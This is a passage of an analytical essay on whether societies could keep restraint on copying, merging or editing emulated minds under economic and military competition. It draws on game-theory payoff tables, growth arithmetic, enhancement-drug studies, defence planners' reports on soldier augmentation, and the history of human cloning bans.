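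Survey evidence is mixed on whether people feel this pressure. Etheridge, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive enhancing supplements and medications in United States Resident Physicians*, invited all 638 trainee doctors at the University of Utah to take part, and 296 did. An estimated 19 per cent used amphetamines to improve their thinking and 11 per cent used modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, although only 7 per cent of respondents reported attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. More than half of the doctors didn't reply, so the true rates could be quite different. Most respondents said they felt pressure to perform and feared being left behind, but most denied feeling pressure to take drugs because colleagues did. Use is much rarer in some other groups. *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use* found that nearly 3 per cent of more than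 6,000 randomly selected German employees had ever taken prescription drugs to support their mental performance.

Colleagues' drug use could affect the Utah doctors by raising the standard of work that hospitals expect, even if the doctors are right that they don't imitate their colleagues. In *Swiss University Students’ Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, 56 per cent of students agreed that such drugs may increase what universities demand. In an earlier study by the same researchers, under 3 per cent thought that other people's use was enough to justify taking the drugs.

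Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness*, tested how friends' drug use affects students' willingness to take a memory drug. They asked 2,877 German students to read about a student considering the drug before an exam, and to rate from 0 to 9 whether they would take it in her position. The researchers randomly varied details of the story, including how many of her friends used such drugs. Ratings were 29 per cent higher when half of her friends did than when none did, and 32 per cent higher when all of them did. But the average rating was only about 1, so these increases amount to roughly a third of a point. Sixty-five per cent of the students firmly refused. Very strong criticism from people around her reduced ratings by 29 per cent, slightly more than enough to cancel the effect of all her friends using such drugs.

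The students' own moral views mattered far more. On a seven-point scale of how immoral they considered such drugs, each step towards disapproval cut their willingness by about a third, so the most disapproving students were about a tenth as willing as the least disapproving. A drug that tripled the amount a user could memorise raised ratings by only 33 per cent compared with one that added 5 per cent. The students were answering about an imaginary drug, and those about to fail a real exam might give less weight to their moral views.

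The drugs available now offer much smaller gains. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* pooled studies of healthy adults and found that prescription stimulants improved accuracy on tests of processing speed by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. It found no change in planning or decision-making, though few studies had measured them. A double-blind trial described in *Enhancement stimulants* found no effect of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, on many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

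The drugs may change motivation more than ability. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports a double-blind trial in which 40 adults took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. Each time, they tried to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. On the drugs they tended to spend longer and move more items in and out, but they were no more likely to find the best solution and packed slightly less value on average. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, apparently because they searched less systematically. The trial was small and tested only single doses, and a puzzle is only a rough stand-in for a job. But a drug that makes people work harder for no better result has some of the drawbacks of Bostrom's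 second scenario without the extra output.

The stimulant evidence suggests that friends' behaviour has a modest influence, and that many people would refuse even a large improvement in memory. Bostrom's scenarios can still happen if most people refuse, provided that those who don't can multiply. A student who takes Adderall may win a university place that someone else wanted, but she can't copy herself to take more places.

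## Why a society that prefers restraint may be unable to keep it

If most people in a country would refuse to copy, merge or edit themselves, they can pass a law that stops everyone else there from doing it. Whether the law lasts depends largely on countries where it doesn't apply.

### Rules inside a country and competition between countries

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every owner runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others start switching theirs off too. Once more than 300 filters are off,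 even the owners without filters earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone ran one. They could all sign a pact, but each owner does best if everybody else signs and he doesn't.

Inside one country, a government can solve this with an inspector and a fine of $300 a month. It could also help people who want minds with friendships and hobbies to exist far in the future. Bostrom points out that a million people might all want this and still spend their money on other things, because no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. A $10 tax on each of them would raise $10 million for the purpose, and they might all be glad to pay it if the others had to pay it too.

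No government can tax or fine other countries in this way. Bostrom argued that if one country suppressed selection among its own people, selection would still occur between countries. Those that put output first would grow faster than those that protected leisure or friendship, until the restrained countries became marginal, disappeared or repealed their laws. Leaders who foresaw this might repeal the laws before they had lost anything. Shulman added that the less regulated country might spread its values as it became more powerful.

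Bostrom makes a broad exception for laws that maximise a country's total productivity. The filter rule raises the lake's combined profit from nothing to $700,000 a month, so a lake economy with the rule would outgrow one without it. The same goes for a ban on stimulants that deprive students of sleep and only change who comes top in an exam. Competition between countries favours restraints like these, but it works against those that give up output for something people value more, such as Hughes's proposal that emulations keep 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves.

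### Two games between two countries

Suppose two countries, North and South, each decide whether to allow some practice that most of their citizens dislike. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything the leaders care about, including restraint for its own sake. North's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | South abstains | South adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
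| North adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South abstains, North gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If South adopts, North gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. North therefore does better by adopting, whatever South does, and South is in the same position. Both adopt and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because North would adopt even if it were certain that South would abstain.

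Now suppose that adopting alone is worth only 2.5.

| | South abstains | South adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| North adopts | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South abstains, North now prefers to abstain as well. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual adoption, since neither side wants to be the only abstainer. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. With these payoffs, if *p* is the chance that South abstains, North expects 1 + 2*p* from abstaining and 2 + 0.5*p* from adopting, so it should abstain only if *p* is above two thirds.

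The two kinds of situation differ in what it takes to escape them, though Alexander treats both as the same trap. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks the rules or fails to enforce them. Everyone hates the system but obeys out of fear of everyone else. If they all stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, so a trusted public signal might be enough to free them. The owners on the lake, however, need an inspector, because each gains by switching off his filter even when all the others are running.

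A strong dislike of the practice makes the stag hunt more likely, because it lowers the value of being the only adopter. But the game depends on the leaders' payoffs. If the leaders gain power from adoption and their citizens bear most of the harm, the two countries can be in a prisoner's dilemma even though nearly everyone in both would be content with restraint.

### What repetition adds, and when it stops working

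Countries deal with each other year after year, so North can promise to abstain for as long as South does and to adopt permanently if South ever breaks the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that breaks it gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Suppose its leaders give each round half the weight of the round before. The later losses then add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which comes to 1 and cancels the gain. If they give later rounds any more weight than this, breaking the agreement loses the country more than it gains.

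This condition is easy to meet. Leaders who discount the future by 5 per cent a year weight next year's gains and losses at 0.95 of this year's. Even if South could adopt in secret and gain 1 every year until North noticed, South would benefit from cheating only if North took about 14 years or more to find out.

The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a single round as the only adopter puts South permanently ahead, North cannot retaliate, and South gets 4 in every round while North gets 1. Cheating then gains South 1 in every round instead of only the first, so the more South cares about the future, the more attractive cheating becomes.

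In the cases in between, one breach wins for good with probability *q*. After breaking the agreement, South expects 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) in each later round instead of 3. If *w* is the weight on the next round, restraint is the better choice for South only if *w*(1 − *q*) is at least 0.5. At a weight of 0.95, the agreement holds as long as *q* stays below about 47 per cent. But leaders will act on their own estimate of *q*, and people who are planning to overtake a rival often overestimate their chances. North's leaders also have to consider what South's leaders believe.

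### How quickly a lead grows

The chance that a breach is decisive depends heavily on growth rates. Suppose two emulation economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five. After a year, the faster one has doubled 13 times and the slower one 10.4 times, so the faster one is about six times as large. The ratio of their sizes doubles every 20 weeks.

A fairly modest law could cause that difference. If an economy reinvests everything it produces in more computers and more copies, its growth rate is proportional to what each computer produces. A rule giving emulations a fifth of their working time off would therefore lengthen a doubling time of four weeks to five. Under Hughes's 30 per cent rule, the doubling time would be about 5.7 weeks, and after a year the country's economy would be about a fifteenth the size of its rival's.

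At present-day rates of growth, the same kind of law does much less damage. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 3 is 1.6 times as large after 50 years, and it would need about 187 years to build up a sixfold lead. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom says that even modest average growth has profound effects over long periods, but it matters a great deal to a government whether those effects take a year or two centuries. Suppose a parliament needs a year to notice that a ban is costly and repeal it. In that time, the country falls 1 per cent behind if it grows at 3 per cent a year and its rival at 4, but it falls behind sixfold if its economy doubles every five weeks and its rival's every four. Repeal wouldn't close that gap, because if both economies then doubled every four weeks, the ratio would stay at six.

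The argument about countries depends on fast growth. Hanson's estimate that an emulation economy would double roughly every month is one of his more optimistic guesses. If it doubled every ten years instead, a country with the one-fifth rule would still have about 87 per cent of its rival's output after a decade, leaving plenty of time to negotiate.

### Competition as a limit on what societies can choose

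The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the idea a more general form in 2015. Scholars of technology have long disagreed about whether technology shapes society or people shape technology to suit themselves. Dafoe argued that both can be right under different conditions, most prominently at different scales. To someone studying a single hospital over ten years, nearly everything about a new machine looks like a choice. To someone comparing many countries over several centuries, much less looks like a choice, because the countries that chose badly may not have survived. Dafoe calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism", meaning that economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last. This can happen even if nobody wants the outcome and the technology has no momentum of its own.

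On this account, a society should have more freedom when its rivals are few, weak or far away. *No True Scotland* collects surprising cases of premodern societies that took different technological paths, and argues that the workable options are broader than people naively assume. Those cases count against strict determinism, but some of the variety may exist because distant societies hardly competed. Emulations could compete worldwide, since anyone can send a contract or a copy over a cable.

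Most states rely overwhelmingly on technology that others invented, and they differ in how intensively they use it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion by states that are ahead. This supports the idea that rivalry changes policy. It is weaker evidence that rivalry overrides reluctance, because citizens often want new technology for their own reasons, and a government that hurries to build power stations isn't forcing anything unwelcome on them.

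Alexander's essay is about the unwelcome cases, in which everyone gives up something precious to stay competitive. He calls such systems Moloch, after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* quotes, he describes one competitor gaining an edge by giving up a value that all of them share. The rest must then do the same or lose their places to someone less scrupulous. They end up as evenly matched as before, but without the value they once shared.

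Alexander also considers why the world isn't worse. A reader summarised his four reasons in a comment on Stuart_Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a response to the essay. People have spare resources that allow some uncompetitive behaviour. Physical limits restrict what they can sacrifice. Economic competition sometimes produces things that customers want. And people coordinate through governments, guilds or friendships. Alexander thinks technology can use up the spare resources and overcome the physical limits.

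This applies especially well to minds. An employer today can't make staff work without sleep for long because they would collapse, but an employer of copyable minds could start a rested copy every hour. Spare resources would also shrink quickly if copies could multiply faster than wealth. Sotala made a similar point about merging in the same discussion, suggesting that separate individuals may exist only because nobody can link brains directly. Customers might still get what they want, although in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario there would eventually be no conscious customers. Restraint would then depend mostly on coordination.

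### What a lone abstainer could keep

The 1 for a country that abstains alone is probably the least justified entry in the payoff tables. In the growth example, the restrained economy still grows about 1,350-fold in a year. Its citizens own a much smaller share of the world than before, but they are extraordinarily rich and may not care about their share.

Suppose abstaining alone is worth 2.2 instead of 1, while the other payoffs stay as they were in the prisoner's dilemma. If South adopts, North now gets 2.2 by abstaining and 2 by adopting, so it abstains. North would still be tempted to adopt if South abstained, but at least one country can now keep its restraint without a treaty, probably the one that cares more about it.

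Whether 2.2 is realistic depends on what the rest of the world does to a small, rich country. A stronger rival might take its wealth, which depends partly on military power. The country could also lose its people. Bostrom warns that minds which value leisure and friendship may not pass those values on for ever, and that every loss must be balanced by an equal flow in the other direction. If 1 per cent of the population left for the adopters each year and nobody arrived or was born, half would be gone in 69 years. Emulations could leave more easily than humans, since emigrating might only require sending a file.

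Trade could make restraint more comfortable. Suppose a worker in South can draft 100 contracts or make 20 chairs in a day, and a worker in North can draft 10 contracts or make 10 chairs. South is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each chair it makes, while North gives up only one. If they trade at three contracts per chair, a worker in North can make ten chairs, keep five, and exchange the rest for 15 contracts. Without trade, she could have had five chairs and only five contracts. South gains too, because it gets five chairs for 15 contracts instead of giving up 25 to make them.

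Bostrom accepts that harmless adopters could benefit everyone else in this way. If minds of the kind he values go from owning all of a world worth 100 to owning a tenth of a world worth 5,000, they have five times as much. The danger comes from things nobody can make more of. If South's growing population bids up the price of land and energy, a worker in North might be able to afford 15 contracts a day but not a meal. People who own land or energy would get richer. A restrained country would therefore need to hold enough of both and make sure its poorer citizens had a share.

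A small disadvantage may also leave a society a lot of slack, because a country that grows only slightly more slowly than its rival can take centuries to fall far behind. In the meantime, a better tax system or fewer civil wars could easily matter more. Stuart_Armstrong gives the example of political parties, which might do best with 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance, so that even fierce competition would leave some substance. A commenter replied that humanity as a whole is less likely to have such slack, since societies without it could overrun those that have it. Armstrong answered that ruthlessly efficient societies have to be highly coordinated, which might push in other directions. People who can coordinate well enough to win a race may also be able to agree to stop one, although coordination within a country doesn't guarantee coordination between countries.

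*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's pessimism seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that assuming 95 per cent selfishness would be enough to change the picture. We can test this on the fish farms if 95 per cent selfishness means valuing a dollar for somebody else at 5 cents. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each, so he would leave it on only if he valued their dollars at about 30 cents. At 5 cents he would still switch it off, but he would have much more reason to campaign for a law requiring filters. A completely selfish owner values a rule that raises everyone's monthly income from nothing to $700 at $700 a month, while the slightly unselfish owner values it at over $35,000. Slight unselfishness therefore wouldn't remove the need for an inspector, but it would make owners much more willing to pay for one.

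Moral concern does less to sustain restraint between countries. In the prisoner's dilemma table, North's leaders would keep to mutual restraint for moral reasons only if they valued a gain for South at least half as much as the same gain for North, and few governments value another country's gains that highly.

### When a forecast starts the race

A prediction that everyone will adopt can also help cause adoption. In the stag hunt, North should abstain if it thinks South is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Suppose advisers persuade both governments that the other has only a 50 per cent chance of abstaining. Abstaining is then worth 2 on average and adopting is worth 2.25, so both adopt. The advisers will appear to have been right, even if both countries would have abstained without the advice.

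In the prisoner's dilemma, such forecasts do no harm, because a country adopts the technology no matter what it expects its rival to do. But it is risky to describe every competition over technology as a prisoner's dilemma, because a wrong description could turn a stable agreement into a race. Bostrom's leaders who give up their protections before anyone has overtaken them may be acting sensibly, or they may be acting on this mistake.

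Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and treats this belief as partly a product of social arrangements. Dotson extends the analysis to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try out new technology without asking permission. This approach suggests checking who benefits when people believe a forecast. A firm that sells uploads as a way to keep up with AI gains customers if people believe that everyone else will buy one. The forecast may still be true, but the firm's interest in it is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the seller.

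Some claims of inevitability also confuse having a technology with using it. Bostrom's 2009 essay proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false, for example if a technology is possible but too difficult ever to build. Even if true, it supports only the premise that copying, merging and editing minds will become possible. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it.

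Forecasts can also encourage restraint. One commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's post suggested that people dislike cheating when they recognise a prisoner's dilemma, and that the real danger comes from situations too complicated for them to recognise as one. If so, a clear warning might make an agreement easier to reach. It is more likely to help if it includes the conditions needed for restraint to last, rather than only a prediction of the outcome.

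### When the pressure overrides the preference

Competition between countries can defeat a widely shared preference for restraint if the following conditions hold:

1. Restraint costs output that a rival would reinvest in growth or power.
2. A country that abstains alone ends up worse off than if it had joined in. A smaller share of the world's wealth isn't enough for this if the country stays safe and its people can afford what they need.
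3. Leaders either prefer being the only adopter to mutual restraint, or don't trust their rivals enough to abstain.
4. Where the temptation is to be the only adopter, a breach is likely to be decisive before anyone can detect and answer it.

The practices differ in how well they meet these conditions. A ban on short-lived rested copies could cut a country's output per computer by more than half, so in an economy that doubles every month it would easily satisfy the first condition and might satisfy the fourth. Merging is a weaker case if merged groups grow only a little faster than groups with contracts, because rivals would have decades to respond. A rule that protects workers' sense of humour might reduce output so little that hardly any government would feel pressure to drop it. In every case, the second condition is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether a richer and faster-growing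 neighbour would leave an abstaining country alone.

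## Military incentives

A richer, faster-growing neighbour might attack a country that abstains from copying, merging or editing minds. The abstaining country's government therefore has to ask what such minds would add to an army, and whether it could defend itself without them.

### What an army would gain

Copying would remove the delay in training. If an army loses 100 drone operators a month (an invented figure) and takes two years to train each replacement, it must keep 2,400 people in training to stay the same size. An army that could copy one trained operator would need no trainees, and its size would depend only on how many computers and drones it could build. It could copy analysts the same way and have each read a different intercepted message. Infantry would gain less until somebody built robot bodies that emulations could fight in.

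Resetting would make loyalty easier to maintain. Suppose 200 officers know an army's most important secrets, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying them in any year. The chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent in the first year and about 86 per cent over ten years. Shulman suggests that a government could instead fill its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a few tested states, perhaps one for every other resident, and replace each copy after it had worked for a short time. He notes that rulers could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent dictatorship.

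But a flaw that the examiners miss in a saved state will be in every copy, whereas 200 human officers are unlikely to defect together. An enemy who steals the file could also run the commander thousands of times to learn how she reacts to each possible attack. And copies might all misjudge the same event. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overrode a false automated warning of an American missile attack. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written jointly with the German armed forces' planning office, uses his case to show the value of human judgement. If copies of one officer had staffed every Soviet warning post, they would probably all have made the same decision.

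Linked minds might coordinate faster. People working in groups often duplicate work or leave it undone because they don't know what the others are doing, and Sotala and Valpola list this as one problem merging could solve. The British and German planners think brain interfaces could eventually network the brains in a headquarters, so that everyone shares one picture of the battle. This would fall far short of merging unless the officers could also recall each other's memories.

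Editing might reduce fear and fatigue, which armies already try to do with drugs. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* mentions the long use of opioids and amphetamines in battle, as well as training and propaganda that alter soldiers' emotions. The UK Ministry of Defence's study warns that altering emotions might prevent killings that soldiers commit out of fear or revenge, but might also suppress the compassion that makes them help wounded enemies and civilians. An enhancement could also make a commander more intelligent but worse at leading people. An army of emulations could look for such side effects in a copy first, which would make it more willing to try edits that nobody would risk on a living soldier.

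### Shulman's contest between two powers

Shulman also argues that superorganisms would fight wars that other societies wouldn't risk. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by self-concerned individuals and the other by superorganisms. Either can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

An attack that would kill 90 per cent of the attacking population would be a disaster for self-concerned members, each of whom would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Someone who cares only about her own life would support it only if victory would make that life more than ten times as valuable to her. Members of a superorganism care about its shared aims, and the survivors can make new members. Growing from a tenth of the old population back to the whole takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which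 is about 13 weeks if the population doubles every four weeks. Shulman concludes that the superorganism's members would regard the loss as no worse than the deletions they accept every day.

The example becomes more alarming if both powers are superorganisms. Each could then recover from the consequences of its own first strike, but not from its rival's. Either power, if it expected an attack, would have a strong reason to strike first, even if it had nothing else to gain from war.

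Shulman's contrast assumes that the people who decide on war share the risk. A self-concerned president with a good bunker may face much less than a 90 per cent chance of death, and he may care little whether other people die. Superorganisms may also have aims that a war would damage. One that exists to protect its founders' human families, for example, can't replace those families in 13 weeks.

### Whether the attacker could rebuild

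The 13-week recovery assumes that the attacker's economy can grow as fast after retaliation as before. A strike that kills 90 per cent of emulations probably also destroys most of the computers they run on. If a tenth of everything survives, including factories and power stations, the smaller economy could in principle still double every four weeks. If only 1 per cent of the chip factories survive, and the economy can't grow without them, a full recovery takes about 6.6 doublings, or 27 weeks. If none survive and the first new one takes a year to build, a neutral country's economy that doubles every four weeks will grow about 8,000-fold in that year.

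A neutral country weakens the case for attacking even if the recovery goes perfectly. Suppose the attacker, the victim and a bystander start out equal, and the war leaves the attacker at a tenth of the bystander's size. The attacker regains its old size in 13 weeks, but by then the bystander has also grown tenfold, and if both keep growing at the same rate, the bystander stays ten times as large. To stay level, the attacker would have to capture 90 per cent of the victim's economy intact. A strike that completely destroys the other side would leave little to capture, although Shulman expects the attacker to build new hardware "using the spoils of war". The attack he describes makes most sense when there are only two powers, or when one can take the other's computers without wrecking them.

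Stored copies are much easier to protect than factories, because a saved mind is data that its owner can hide in many places. This helps both the attacker and the victim, whose people might survive as files in an ally's archive. Self-concerned emulations who regard restoration from a backup as survival would expect to lose only their memories since the last save, provided someone later has a spare computer and wants to run them. They might be nearly as willing to fight as the superorganism. The result depends partly on what people believe about survival, and selection could change those beliefs.

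A superorganism's indifference to casualties makes it harder to deter, but a defender could still threaten its factories and energy supply rather than its members. Destroying its archives would be even more effective, but it could start again from a single hidden copy of a good template, whereas power stations and chip factories are large and hard to move. Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests that emulations might live in a few giant cities, which would also concentrate their hardware. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then wipe out the whole population. A superorganism planning an attack could spread out its hardware first, but its emulations would then communicate more slowly and a rival might notice.

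### Stealing computers instead of bombing them

An attacker who took over a rival's computers through a network would capture them intact, whereas bombing would destroy them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal.

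Stealing computers would matter more than it does now because the thief could fill them with copies of its own trained soldiers, who could help with the next theft. Suppose two countries each run a million emulations, and one seizes a tenth of the other's computers and fills them with its own copies. It then has 1.1 million minds to its rival's 900,000. If it repeats this every month, each time taking a tenth of what the rival has left, after seven months it has about three times as many minds as its rival. The victim could disconnect its most important machines, but it would lose some of the trade and coordination that made them useful.

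Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software, but add that openness could be more dangerous than secrecy if computers turn out to be impossible to secure, which is also when theft would be easiest.

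### What defence planners have written

Nobody has planned a war between emulations, but some defence planners reason much as the argument predicts when they write about drugs, implants and other enhancements for living soldiers. In the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's study, a British and a German general write that their likely opponents won't accept the ethical and legal limits that Britain and Germany do, and are already working on augmentation. The study warns that countries may have to develop human augmentation or surrender influence, prosperity and security to those that do. It predicts that national interest will settle the matter, rather than ethicists or public opinion. In a blog post comparing augmentation to cyber warfare, Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (2021) wrote that users of such technology "have the advantage over those that cannot or will not".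 Those that "will not" use it are abstainers in the sense used here.

Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) looked more critically at the claim about adversaries in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, which reports a year-long assessment for the US Department of Defense. They found a general belief in the United States that adversaries would more readily adopt technologies that Americans reject on ethical grounds, but they write that adversaries' attitudes "have never been verified". Most of the study group shared this belief, and they traced it to anecdotes about individual scientists. These included He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos, and Denis Rebrikov, a Russian who said he intended to implant edited embryos in women.

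The first anecdote is weak evidence about the Chinese government because, as the British and German planners record, that government jailed He Jiankui for three years. The planners also mention that Russia has announced genetic testing of its soldiers, but testing doesn't change a soldier's genes. They add that a Chinese military academy leads the country's experiments on augmentation, though this doesn't show which experiments the government would forbid.

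In a stag hunt, a false belief about a rival is enough to start a race. The British and German planners warn of a new arms race unless governments begin talking early and regularly. Emanuel and colleagues' first recommendation was a survey of attitudes around the world. Although they doubted that rivals were less scrupulous, they also recommended a national effort to maintain American dominance, because Chinese research was outpacing uncoordinated investment in the United States.

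France drew the clearest line on enhancing soldiers. Its defence ethics committee gave the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, an opinion on the "augmented soldier" in September 2020, and the ministry published it that December. Parly summed up the French position as accepting Iron Man's armour but rejecting Spider-Man's genetic mutation. In an interview with Philosophie Magazine (2021), the scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer explained this as a distinction between changes made on the body and changes made in it. In a speech published by the ministry, Parly called changes that cross the body's barrier "invasive" and gave caffeine and vaccination as existing examples.

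The distinction between enhancements that enter the body and those that stay outside it is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure how much a soldier changes. Coffee goes into the body, while a helmet that stimulates the brain through the skull stays outside. The distinction would have no obvious meaning for emulations, because they have no skin and every edit to them is internal.

The committee also supported research. IRSEM (2021), a French military research institute, said several military powers were already developing augmented soldiers, so France was setting its limits with competitors in mind. Writing in Le Monde, Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021) objected in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré* that modifying combatants' human characteristics was unjustifiable, and called for a debate well beyond defence circles.

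The British and German planners mostly ask about limits, such as whether a soldier who refuses an augmentation would be disobeying a lawful order, and whether augmenting her against her will would be assault. They doubt that people trained to obey can give fully voluntary consent. They advise starting with better sleep, nutrition and monitoring, which are cheap and raise few ethical problems. Emanuel and colleagues want researchers to validate devices before the armed forces use them, track their long-term effects, and prepare legal and ethical rules in advance. They also recommend countering the dystopian picture of enhancement in films and other media. They present this as public education, and suggest that it would help identify valid concerns such as privacy. But it also shows how a government that fears falling behind can try to reduce its citizens' reluctance instead of overriding it.

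They thought demand for medical treatment would come first, and that devices which restore lost abilities would get people used to the technology. They didn't expect armies to drive most of the change. They thought soldiers were unlikely to let surgeons remove healthy eyes, but that those who had already lost their sight might accept artificial eyes that see more than natural ones.

The present gains are small. Emanuel and colleagues expected specialised troops to use neural implants by 2030 and many more troops to do so by 2050. *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), an assessment on the British military commentary site Wavell Room, is much more cautious. It finds the evidence that laboratory results translate into military usefulness "not yet convincing", and says that powered exoskeletons still have a fundamental energy supply problem.

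Planners therefore already worry about less scrupulous rivals, even though the enhancements are modest and the evidence about those rivals is thin. This makes it more plausible that they would also worry about rivals copying minds, where the gains could be far larger. But the British-German and American studies are not official policy, and planners have a professional reason to take threats seriously. Studies of drugs, implants and exoskeletons also cannot show that copied or merged minds would win wars. Even the direct links between brains that Emanuel and colleagues predict would let soldiers exchange messages and data faster while remaining separate people.

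### Whether deterrence or allies could protect an abstainer

An abstaining country can deter an attack without matching its rival's army if it can do enough damage in return. Suppose it has 200 nuclear warheads, and ten would be enough to destroy the rival's main factories and power stations. If one warhead in twenty survives a first strike and gets through the rival's defences, ten arrive, even if the rival's army is many times larger.

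A rival with better technology could weaken this deterrent, however. If the rival's defences improve until only one warhead in a hundred gets through, an abstainer with 200 warheads could land only two, and would need 1,000 to restore the threat of landing ten. Shulman argues that a large enough economic or technological lead would let one power disarm the others. How long deterrence protects an abstainer therefore depends on how quickly the lead grows. At today's growth rates, a country whose restraint slows its growth by one percentage point a year could probably keep up its deterrent for generations. If economies double every month, it might have a year or less before its submarines and missiles are obsolete.

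Nuclear weapons are also a poor deterrent against small attacks. Few governments would launch missiles over the theft of a tenth of their processor time, especially if they weren't sure who had done it. The British and German planners expect augmentation to make aggression harder to attribute and credible deterrence harder to maintain. A state that abstained and had good missiles but weak computer security could still lose most of its computers through a series of small thefts.

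Abstainers could form alliances to defend each other, but their combined strength would still shrink relative to an adopter's if restraint slowed them all down. Suppose ten countries each start level with a single adopter that doubles its output every four weeks, and all ten let emulations keep 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves. Together, the ten would have about two thirds of the adopter's output after one year and less than a twentieth after two.

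An abstainer could also rely on an ally that has adopted the practices, which could let a reluctant population live as it wishes for as long as the ally stays friendly. But the ally might make adoption a condition of protection, arguing that it can't coordinate with officers who think a hundred times more slowly than its own. The British and German planners already worry that uneven use of augmentation will make it harder for allied forces to work together, and Emanuel and colleagues want NATO to discuss the problem.

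A reluctant society might instead allow copying only in its armed forces. The British-German study considers a mild version of this, in which surgeons remove or downgrade military implants when soldiers return to civilian life. Most citizens could go on living as individuals, and if the army used only a small share of the country's computers, the burden might be bearable. The country would still grow more slowly than one that copied minds freely, so its army would eventually fall behind. Its citizens would also have to trust an army of copies that was far more united than they were, and whoever chose and tested the original could decide whose orders the army obeyed.

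## Technologies that societies refused or adopted under pressure

No society has yet had to decide whether to copy or merge minds, but many have tried to hold back from other technologies that could have given them an advantage. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to collect cases where this succeeded. It counts a technology as a resisted temptation if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from it but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This excludes a government that gives up a weapon because it fears for its own safety, or a firm that drops a product nobody would buy.

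Cases can be compared on four factors drawn from the reasoning about North and South: the size of the advantage, how soon it arrives, how easily others can detect cheating, and how many parties have to agree. If that reasoning is right, restraint should fail most often where someone can gain a large advantage quickly and hide it.

### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, as did dozens of other countries around that time. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States never passed a federal ban. A company linked to a religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no evidence. Chinese scientists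 cloned two macaques in 2018 after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Human cloning is therefore probably possible, though with many failed pregnancies, but nobody is known to have done it.

Societies have given up very little by refusing to clone people. A human clone would be a baby with someone else's genes but none of their memories, so she would be no more useful to an employer than any other child. People have used cloning where it did offer an advantage. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament riding six clones of one mare. But people also object much less to cloning horses, so we can't tell from this contrast how much of the restraint about humans comes from the lack of an advantage.

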